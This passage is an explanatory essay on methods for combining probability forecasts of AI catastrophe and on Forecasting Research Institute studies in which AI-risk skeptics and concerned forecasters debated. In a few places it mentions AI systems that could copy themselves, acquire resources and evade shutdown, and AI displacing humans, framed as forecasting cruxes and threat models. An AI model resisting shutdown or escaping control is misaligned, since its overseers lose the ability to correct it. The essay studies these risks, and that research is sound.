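Suppose, using invented starting points, that the concerned group had started at 10% and the skeptical group at 0.1%. The concerned group's odds of catastrophe would have risen from 0.111 to 0.25, a likelihood ratio of 2.25, and the skeptical group's from 0.0010 to 0.0012, a ratio of 1.2. Multiplied together, these give a likelihood ratio of 2.7 in favour of catastrophe. An aggregator who started at 0.1% would end at 0.27%, one who started at 1% would end at 2.7%, and one who started at 10% would end at 23%.

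The method replaces the experts' priors with the aggregator's. Two aggregators who started at 0.1% and 10% would still have odds that differed by a factor of 111 after hearing both groups. In this example, the aggregator's prior influences the result far more than anything the experts learned.

The result also depends on what the aggregator believes about the experts' priors. In the table below, the skeptical group always starts at 0.1%, and only the concerned group's starting point changes:

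| Aggregator's prior | Concerned group started at 1% | Concerned group started at 10% | Concerned group started at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.27% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 23% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 77% | 23% | 12% |

If the concerned group started from a higher prior, its 20% estimate implies weaker evidence for the outcome, so an aggregator who thinks the group is biased towards alarm should update less on that estimate.

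### Finding a prior for a group

A committee has no obvious prior of its own. Dietrich treats the group as a single Bayesian and derives the formula above by assuming that each member updates by Bayes' rule, that the group updates on everything any member knows, that the members' private evidence is independent, and that the group accepts each member's own reading of that evidence. In one of Dietrich's examples, only one juror notices a suspicious smile. The others don't know what a suspicious smile looks like, so they can't correct that juror's reading.

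These assumptions leave the group's prior open. Dietrich suggests a uniform prior, a prior chosen by some appointed person, or a pool of the members' priors. The last option may seem to bring back the original problem, but Dietrich argues that priors are easier to pool than forecasts. They rest only on information that everyone shares, so no member deserves extra weight for knowing more. With the invented priors of 10% and 0.1%, the choice still matters a great deal:

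| Group's prior | Result after both groups' evidence |
|---|---|
| Geometric pool of the two priors, 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Linear pool of the two priors, 5.05% | 12.6% |
| Uniform, 50% | 73% |

Dietrich also considers omitting the group's prior, which is equivalent to using a uniform prior, as an approximation when the combined evidence is strong. Here the evidence is weak, and the approximation gives a figure far above either group's forecast. Geometrically pooling the forecasts themselves gives 1.7%. This method uses the same compromise prior of 1.0% but averages the two groups' evidence instead of adding it.

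Asking for priors as well as forecasts solves a problem from the previous section, where no rule could treat both shared and private evidence correctly. Suppose new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10. If only one member sees it, only that member's forecast changes. If everyone sees it, everyone's prior and forecast change, because the prior now includes it as shared information. Dietrich proves that if the group pools its members' priors geometrically, its odds rise tenfold in both cases, which here raises its probability from 2.8% to 22%. A rule that uses only the forecasts can't do this, because it can't distinguish two members who saw the same evidence from two who each found something new.

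In *A theory of Bayesian groups*, Dietrich later distinguished six versions of the requirement that a group update like a Bayesian. They differ in whether the evidence reaches one member, all of them or any number, and in whether the group itself assigns the evidence a probability. A panel that forecasts only catastrophe, for example, assigns no probability to a failed safety test. Ordinary averaging violates all six versions, and the rules that satisfy them are forms of geometric pooling. Dietrich also objects that supra-Bayesian beliefs belong to the outside planner who holds them rather than to the group. By that standard, an official who starts at 1% and reports 2.7% is giving an informed personal opinion, and should not present it as the forecasters' view.

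### What the aggregator would have to know

Nobody knows what priors the concerned and skeptical groups started from. An aggregator might use their initial medians, 25% and 0.10%, as substitutes. The likelihood ratios would then be 0.75 and 1.2, which together would lower an aggregator's own probability from 1% to 0.9%. But these ratios reflect only how the groups' medians changed during the debate, and leave out everything the groups had learned about AI before it.

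Pettigrew and Weisberg think that people can sometimes report their priors. Someone may say that they used to believe one thing and have gradually come to believe another, and some fields have a conventional prior that everyone uses. Dogramaci and Horowitz argue for the Uniqueness Thesis by saying that a single correct way of reading evidence would let people benefit from one another's research just by hearing the conclusions. Pettigrew and Weisberg reply that people only need to know which prior each of them used. If everyone agreed on a prior by convention, the choice could be as arbitrary as which side of the road to drive on.

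A forecasting body could adopt this idea by asking everyone to reason from a prior of, say, 1%. This would help only if forecasters could work out what they would now believe if they had started there. They may not be able to, because, as Dietrich points out, people have some experiences, such as hearing a sound for the first time, that they had never conceived of and so had no prior opinion about. Some of what AI researchers have seen may be of this kind. Dietrich adds that even if everyone did once share a prior, they wouldn't remember it.

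You may not be able to separate a forecast into a prior and evidence. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two people who sort chicks by sex for a living but can't explain how they do it. They look at the same chick, and one is 70% confident that it is male while the other is 90% confident. They might be responding to different visual cues, or to the same cue in different ways, and neither knows which.

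Like the multiplicative pool, the formula counts shared evidence twice. Suppose the ratios of 2.25 and 1.2 both include a published result that favours catastrophe by 2 to 1. Counting that result only once gives a combined ratio of 1.35, which takes an aggregator from 1% to 1.3% instead of 2.7%. If everybody has seen the result, Dietrich treats it as part of everybody's prior, including the aggregator's.

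Evidence that only some members share is harder to handle. In Dietrich's example, one juror hears the first witness, another hears the second, and a third hears both. To combine their opinions, the jury has to divide by an additional opinion based only on what the third juror shares with the other two. In the worst case, every subset of the panel shares something that nobody else knows and must submit its own opinion, which means 1,023 opinions for a panel of ten.

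After eight weeks of debate, the concerned and skeptical groups may have had little private evidence left. If so, their priors, in Dietrich's sense, would nearly equal their final forecasts, and both likelihood ratios would be close to 1. An aggregator who used the formula would learn almost nothing from either forecast and would have to study the shared evidence directly.

Experts can also read the same evidence differently. If 2.25 and 1.2 are two readings of one body of evidence, multiplying them makes no sense. The aggregator has to choose a single ratio, and any value between those two would raise 1% to between 1.2% and 2.2%. Someone who rejects an expert's prior may also have little reason to accept that expert's reading of, for example, a theoretical argument that AI would seek power. For a strict Bayesian, as noted earlier, that reading is part of the prior.

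### Multiplying when the prior is unknown

Easwaran and colleagues propose a shortcut for people who can't do the full calculation. Their rule, upco (short for "updating on the credences of others"), multiplies your odds by the odds the other person reports. It is the simplest multiplicative pool, with your own opinion as one of the factors. If the two people with the chick use it, they both end up at 95%, higher than either began. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy and consider it an advantage, since the two may have separate evidence for the same conclusion.

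Upco is the prior-removal formula for an expert who started at 50%, or more generally with a uniform prior. Pettigrew and Weisberg illustrate it with an example in which one person gets 5 heads in 20 flips of a coin and another gets 15 in a different 20. Applying upco to the two people's probabilities for each possible bias gives exactly the beliefs of someone who saw 20 heads in 40 flips.

For catastrophe forecasts, assuming a 50% prior can push an aggregator in the wrong direction. If a concerned group forecasts 20%, upco treats its evidence as reassuring because 20% is below 50%, and an aggregator at 1% drops to 0.25%. If the group had really started at 10%, its evidence was alarming and should have raised the aggregator to 2.2%.

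Pettigrew and Weisberg show that in such cases Upco still combines both people's evidence, but applies it to a prior made by multiplying their priors together. In this example, priors of 1% and 10% combine to 0.11%, which the group's evidence raises to 0.25%.

Easwaran and colleagues think this mixing of priors is sometimes desirable. Some experts have data you lack, while others are better at analysing data, and you may want an analyst's prior to influence yours. If someone's prior reflects good reasoning about a new kind of event, you could treat that reasoning like a few extra observations and add it to your own. However, this doesn't help an aggregator who wants the concerned group's data but rejects its prior. Easwaran and colleagues offer upco only as a rule of thumb and suggest modified versions for people who share background knowledge.

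Baccelli and Stewart's argument for geometric pooling can't justify the 1.7% figure for the concerned and skeptical groups either. They show that the geometric pool gives the supra-Bayesian answer when people share a prior and report their full probabilities. They extend the result to some cases without a shared prior, but only if people agree on the relative probabilities of all the possibilities that nobody has ruled out. On a yes-or-no question where nobody has ruled out either answer, that requires identical forecasts, and the two groups' forecasts differ. Baccelli and Stewart quote Aumann's view that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but "not if we are talking about 'innate' differences in priors".

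### Planning for the worst case

An aggregator who knows neither the experts' priors nor how their evidence is related can look for a formula that never does very badly. Arieli and colleagues began this line of work in 2018. They compare a formula's answer with that of an imaginary forecaster who knows the prior, has seen both experts' evidence and knows how that evidence arises. The formula's regret is the average squared difference between the two answers, and the aim is to keep it low even in the worst case.

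Arieli and colleagues assumed that the experts' evidence bears directly on whether the event will happen. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, point out that it often bears only on conditions that make the event more or less likely. Suppose rain has a 10% chance in settled weather and a 50% chance in unsettled weather, and the two are equally common. The prior for rain is then 30%. Two experts with independent evidence about the weather each say 40%, so each is 75% confident that it is unsettled. Together, their evidence makes unsettled weather 90% likely and rain 46% likely. The prior-removal formula, applied directly to rain, gives 51%, which is too high because the chance of rain is only 50% even when the weather is certain to be unsettled.

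The same error could affect AI forecasts, because experts mostly have evidence about how dangerous the situation is, and even a very dangerous situation might end well. To correct for it, an aggregator would need to know how likely catastrophe is in each kind of situation.

Chen and colleagues study a rule for two experts that does not use this information or the prior. It adds the experts' log-odds and multiplies the total by 0.585. This value is a compromise between 0.5, which would give the ordinary average of log-odds, and 1, which would give upco and count the prior twice. For example, if the prior is 80% and two experts with independent evidence each say 89%, the correct answer is 94%. Adding their log-odds gives 98.5%, and the 0.585 rule gives 92%.

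If the experts' evidence is independent once the underlying conditions are known, this rule's regret never exceeds 0.0255. The simple average of the two forecasts can have a regret of 0.0625. Chen and colleagues also prove that no formula can guarantee a regret below 0.0234, so their rule is close to the best possible.

The proof uses two situations that an aggregator who sees only the two experts' forecasts can't tell apart. In the first, the chance of the event is either 0 or 5/6, and in the second it is either 1/6 or 1. In both, each expert reports either 1/6 or 5/6. When the experts disagree, the correct answer in the first situation is 5/6, because only the expert who gave the higher number has conclusive evidence. In the second it is 1/6, because only the expert who gave the lower number does.

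The 0.585 rule gives 0.86% for the concerned and skeptical groups, about half of what averaging their log-odds gives. But its guarantee is of little use for forecasts this low, because a regret of 0.0255 corresponds to a typical error of 16 percentage points. If the right answer lay anywhere between 0.12% and 20%, always answering 10% would give a regret of at most about 0.01. The guarantee also requires the experts' evidence to be independent. With no limit on how their evidence is related, the best possible guarantee is a regret of 0.25, which always answering 50% achieves.

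The word "prior-agnostic" in the paper's title applies only to the aggregator. Both experts know the true prior and update from it, so they share it. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) assumes that the aggregator knows the prior too, and that the experts are calibrated, meaning that events to which they give 20% happen 20% of the time. These assumptions could suit a hospital with years of records, which is one of Tang and Zhang's examples, but nobody has such records for human extinction.

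Regret is defined only if there is a shared prior, because the imaginary forecaster starts from it. If the concerned and skeptical groups have different priors, each could have its own imaginary forecaster, and the aggregator would have to choose one before measuring how well any formula does.

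## What happened when people with opposed forecasts of AI catastrophe debated them?

The forecasts of 20% and 0.12% come from the later of two studies in which the Forecasting Research Institute had people with opposed views about AI risk debate them. If they disagree mainly because each side has evidence or arguments the other lacks, long discussion should bring their forecasts together, but in both studies the forecasts stayed far apart.

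### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank staff who study existential risk. Over four stages, participants forecast and discussed risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, they also tested bonuses for predicting other participants' answers.

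The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

In the two AI rows, the experts are AI specialists, and "catastrophe" is a much broader category than the existential catastrophe defined earlier. The experts' and superforecasters' odds of extinction caused by AI differ by a factor of about 8. The factor of 208 between the concerned and skeptical groups is much larger mainly because the Institute chose their members for disagreeing, so it does not represent the usual gap between AI experts and superforecasters.

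The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money offered for persuading others. Later events have not favoured either side. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the groups have been about equally accurate on near-term questions.

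Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the lack of movement in forecasts would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayesians. They find it less puzzling if participants were seeking confirmation of what they already believed, on questions that would not be settled soon enough to embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts.

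The puzzle assumes that the forecasters share a prior, in which case they should move together as they exchange views. Bayesians with different priors need not do so. A high prior for long-run danger would also produce forecasts that are extreme only in the long run. The overestimates are harder to explain this way, because people can know that their own prior is unusual.

People who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological and nuclear threats. Knowledge about AI has little bearing on nuclear war, so the correlation suggests that the forecasts also reflect a broad expectation about how fragile the world is, or perhaps just a habit of giving high or low numbers.

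Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Institute's announcement, one doubted they had ever had a conversation in a written comment thread that changed minds. Another recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the question in the meantime. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Outside critics suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the case for AI risk. The Institute designed its next study partly to test these complaints.

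### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

The 2023 study, which ran through April and May, was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. They expected each concerned participant to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%.

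The Institute paid people by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31. The organisers asked the skeptics to read a series of essays on AI risk, and most skeptics questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators joined most calls and stepped in when the online discussion turned combative.

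| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned group, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptical group, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptical group, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. On the log-odds scale it shrank by only about 8%, as the ratio of the odds fell from 333 to 208.

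The debate caused little of this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the attention AI had begun to receive from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another changed a number only to correct a typing error.

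By the end, the most worried skeptic's forecast (2%) was close to that of the least worried concerned participant (2.4%), while the highest forecast among the skeptics was 20,000 times the lowest. Averaging the log-odds of the groups' medians gives 1.7%, but using their means gives 3.7%, so the combined forecast depends on how each group is summarised.

The gap remained large when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, with medians of 32% and 1%. Part of the original gap might have come from the definition of existential catastrophe, since a skeptic could expect mass death and still think that some people would survive and recover.

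The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might have failed to engage with or understand each other's arguments, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things over the longer term, or disagreed about matters well beyond AI.

### Did the groups understand each other?

At the end of the study, everyone listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. Both groups knew that the skeptics thought killing every human would be very hard and distrusted theoretical arguments without real examples. Both knew that the concerned group thought progress was fast and that competition would make developers careless. They also knew the argument from instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to AI systems with very different goals.

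A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics, in describing their opponents' views, had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. A concerned participant said the two sides often reason differently, with skeptics asking what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplying the probabilities, and concerned people asking what would have to go right for it to survive.

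An invented example shows how much this can matter. One forecaster thinks a catastrophe requires four failures, each with a 20% chance given the earlier ones, and so puts the risk at 0.16%. Another thinks survival requires four successes, each with a 95% chance given the earlier ones, and so puts the risk at 19%. Neither gives an extreme probability for any single step. Most of the difference comes from what each assumes will happen by default, and that assumption works much like a prior.

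Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in the body of their study and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because although seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, some people on each side still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. People can also summarise an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

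### What would change a forecaster's mind by 2030?

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's forecast of catastrophe. They turned 33 of these suggestions into forecasting questions. Forecasters spent about ten minutes on each of the 33, and about an hour on each of four questions. They estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of existential catastrophe if it was. The researchers then calculated what the forecast of catastrophe would have to be if the answer was no.

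They compared the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of existential catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it will copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her forecast will rise to 28% if that happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't.

The measure scores each change on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than going from 15% to 18%. The score for a change from an old probability to a new one is

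new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old)).

With base-10 logarithms, Alice's rise to 28% scores 0.0080 and her fall to 15.7% scores 0.0027. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a value of information of 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.217, so this question is about 2% as informative as a perfect answer. The concerned group's best questions about the years to 2030 were roughly that informative.

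Several popular questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release. The concerned group gave required testing an 80% chance and the skeptics gave it 10%, yet neither median forecast of catastrophe would change with the answer. Many of the groups' disagreements about the near future were unrelated to why they disagreed about catastrophe.

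### Why the best question would barely narrow the gap

Value of discrimination measures how much closer two people should expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer to a question. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with an ideal case. One person gives extinction from AI a 1% chance and another gives it 40%. Both would put the chance of extinction at 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and at less than 1% if it doesn't. They differ only because one gives such growth a 1% chance and the other 44%. By 2030 they will know whether it has happened and will agree almost completely.

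No real question came close to this. The best one asked whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar organisation would conclude that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. There were 121 ways to pair a skeptic with a concerned participant, and for 49 of those pairs some version of this question promised the most agreement. The researchers illustrate its typical effect with two participants under the invented names Blake and Yael:

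| | Blake (skeptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of existential catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To calculate the expected gap, the researchers needed a single probability that evaluators would find the abilities, so they averaged Blake's and Yael's log-odds, which gives 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives 21.7 points, about 1 point less than the original gap of 22.7. The researchers report a reduction of 1.2 points because they measured the disagreement on a logarithmic scale, found that it shrank by 5.35%, and took that percentage of the original gap.

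The effect is small partly because coherent forecasters can't expect their own forecasts to rise or fall on average. Weighted by Yael's probabilities, the possible rise to 30.5% and the possible fall to 19.4% cancel out, so Yael still expects a gap of 22.7 points. The expected gap narrows only for someone who thinks, like Blake, that evaluators probably won't find these abilities and that Yael will probably be reassured. With Blake's 15% probability that evaluators will find them, the expected gap is 20.9 points, so the value of a crux also depends on whose probability is used.

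The median concerned participant gave a positive answer a 25% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1%. A positive answer would raise the skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe from 0.10% to 1% and leave the concerned group's at 25%. Some concerned participants would take it as a sign that danger was arriving sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time. A negative answer would lower the concerned group's median to 22.8% and leave the skeptics' at 0.10%. Either way, the medians would still be more than 22 points apart, though a positive answer would reduce the ratio between the two groups' odds from 333 to 33.

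Most of the expected convergence comes from a negative answer to this question, which might reassure the concerned group. A negative answer can't arrive before the deadline at the end of 2030, which is still four years away as of late 2026.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups came much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of harms over a longer time. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10, in each case because of AI. The median probabilities were:

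| When one of these harms first occurs | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a total risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. (The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, since medians need not be consistent with one another.) On these figures, the groups disagree much more about when AI will do great harm than about whether it will.

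But the two groups may have had different harms in mind. The concerned group's median probability of AI deliberately causing human extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the skeptics' was 0.02%. For a large fall in well-being by 2100 because people misused AI, the skeptics' median was higher, at 4% against 2%. The thousand-year totals therefore don't show that the groups would agree about extinction over a longer period.

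The two groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Three skeptics said never, and some participants did not consider such a change bad in itself. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100, so the skeptics expected very capable AI to exist for centuries without taking over. They argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely.

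Some skeptics were concerned about the risk despite their low forecasts. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity.

The groups also disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group gave this a median chance of 43% and the skeptics 2%, and every skeptic gave a lower chance than every concerned participant. People on the same side also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Across both groups, ten forecasters would raise their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if it happened, eight would lower it and four would not change it. Some thought explosive growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would make dangerous AI more likely. More evidence may not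 resolve this kind of disagreement, because some people count the same observation as evidence for catastrophe and others count it as evidence against.

### Whose change of mind counts as evidence?

Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If that happened, the median skeptic would raise their own estimate to 1%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of existential catastrophe, in which case the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%.

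The median skeptic would not react to those researchers at all, whereas concerned participants would become more worried if the researchers did not change their minds. Both sides thought the researchers probably would not, so the question was more likely to drive the groups apart than to bring them together.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were simply following their friends. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something that would persuade you too. The groups did not trust each other's reasoning in this way. The researchers say the groups did not converge because they "started with different priors" and got little new evidence about AI from discussion.

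That reading is plausible, but distrust alone could have had the same effect. In the four-state example earlier, two people with the same prior failed to agree because one doubted the other was listening. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers never asked participants what they would have believed before they knew anything about AI.

The groups' broader outlooks fit fairly well with their having different priors. Skeptics assumed that change is usually slow, and they also said that the world is too complex to follow anyone's theory and that people respond to danger when they see it. Concerned participants said that AI would change the world so much that past frequencies would be a poor guide.

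Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about whether these were differences in worldview. One pointed out that concerned people might trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, which could be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory, because the historical record favours the other side. A third accepted this but added that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Settling the question would require seeing how the same people reason about subjects other than AI, as the researchers propose.

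### Objections to the studies

Neither study used a random sample. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In 2023, the organisers recruited the concerned participants largely through a funder that took AI risk seriously, because critics had complained that the tournament lacked people who could argue the case for AI risk well. They add that several of these participants had strong public forecasting records. Still, 20% is the median for people the organisers picked because they were worried, while the AI experts in the tournament put extinction at 3%.

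This selection affects the size of the gap more than it affects the finding that debate did not close it. But people who have publicly committed to a view may be harder to persuade than most, so less committed forecasters might converge more.

The second study was also small, with 11 people on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues say they kept it small so that participants could engage deeply, but acknowledge that this left them unable to reliably tell many of the cruxes apart. Members of the same group also disagreed so much about the cruxes that the researchers suspect they were measuring many views of AI risk rather than two.

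The wording of questions may also have mattered. A reader on LessWrong objected that one criterion for settling a question in the Forecasting Research Institute's study was far harder to meet than the others. More troubling, in a public survey connected with the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they stated them as odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of as percentages. An employee of the Institute, replying in a personal capacity, thought that the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. A critic answered that even a much weaker effect could change the results substantially. It would matter most for forecasts as low as the skeptics'.

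The forecasts about cruxes are even less reliable. Rosenberg and colleagues had to discard 13 of them, about 2% of the total, as logically incoherent. They also asked one question twice, about whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Concerned participants' median forecast of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, which was lower than the 25% they had started with. An aggregator using these answers to infer how the concerned group reads evidence would have concluded from the quick answers that the group saw such deaths as a sign of greater danger, and from the slower answers that it saw them as a sign of safety.

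## Do experts disagree about priors, or about evidence and definitions?

Rosenberg and colleagues attributed the outcome of the 2023 debate to the different priors the two groups started with. But the groups might also have known different things, meant different things by the question, or disagreed about how AI would cause harm. The organisers had also chosen people who disagreed, which made the gap larger than usual.

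If two people differ only in their priors, shared evidence multiplies their odds by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds stays the same. Suppose both groups saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5. The concerned group would go from 20% to 56% and the skeptical group from 0.12% to 0.60%. The gap in percentage points would almost triple, but the odds would still differ by a factor of 208. If that factor changes as news comes in, the groups are interpreting the news differently or have not seen the same news.

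This test requires repeated forecasts from the same people on the same question. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of 339 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, could eventually provide them. Until then, the best available approach is to estimate how much of the disagreement the other explanations could account for.

### Assuming the same AI progress

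Forecasters might disagree about catastrophe only because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Conditional forecasts, which assume that something has happened, help to check this. If progress can be either slow or rapid, a person's overall forecast should be

(chance of slow progress × risk if slow) + (chance of rapid progress × risk if rapid).

Two people who still differ after both assume rapid progress are not disagreeing about whether progress will be rapid.

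In May and June 2026, the panel's members forecast the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They did so for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

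| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose two people accept these medians and disagree only about progress. If one is certain it will be slow and the other is certain it will be rapid, their forecasts for 2100 are 2% and 10%, and their odds differ by a factor of 5.4. On the log scale, that is about a third of the distance between the concerned and skeptical groups. Most people are much less certain about progress, so disagreement about it should usually explain less than this. But the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, and people who agree about progress until then can still disagree about what comes later.

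Both groups thought powerful AI was very likely to arrive by 2100, so disagreement on that question explains none of the gap between them. The concerned group did expect AI to become dominant much sooner than the other group did, which may account for some of the gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports only medians for the catastrophe questions. These show how much a typical expert's forecast depends on AI progress, but not how much experts disagree once they assume the same progress. The experts' written reasons suggest that they still disagree. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity, and others did not.

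### Uncertainty and disagreement

For other questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) splits the variance of the experts' forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Suppose one economist expects growth of 2% and another expects 4%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The average of their own variances is 1, and the variance of their two central forecasts is also 1, so uncertainty and disagreement each make up half of the total.

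Across all the questions that let experts express a range, Murphy and colleagues found almost the same split, with 49% from uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. Experts can disagree widely. When asked what share of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, a quarter of the experts said more than half and another quarter said less than 10%.

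Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, took this further by combining it with conditional forecasts. They asked economists and other groups about the American economy, both overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. This let them divide the variance in economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030 into four parts:

| Source of variance | Share |
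|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Almost all of the disagreement was therefore about what AI would do to the economy. For the share of adults in the workforce in 2050, disagreement within scenarios rose to 40% of the variance, while disagreement about AI progress stayed at 0.2%. An earlier analysis by Cunningham had concluded instead that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

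The economists did disagree about progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the median economist expected growth to be only 1.3 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Moving 13 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one therefore adds less than 0.2 points to a growth forecast. Within the rapid scenario, the middle half of the economists' growth forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

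These results depend on everyone imagining roughly the same scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that one person might picture AI progress that barely counts as rapid while another pictures something far more capable. Some disagreement about AI would then look like disagreement about economics. The researchers think this effect was small, because people who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. They also dropped 11% to 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, because those answers didn't fit any coherent set of beliefs.

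Economists explained their forecasts by citing historical growth rates, the slow spread of earlier technologies, and ageing populations. Karger and colleagues call these "priors about economics and institutions", which fits the earlier account of reference classes. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study, reports that people with the highest growth forecasts tended to write about scientific breakthroughs instead. The survey displayed historical data prominently, and the researchers suspect that some people kept their forecasts too close to it. If so, the forecasts may understate how much people's priors differ.

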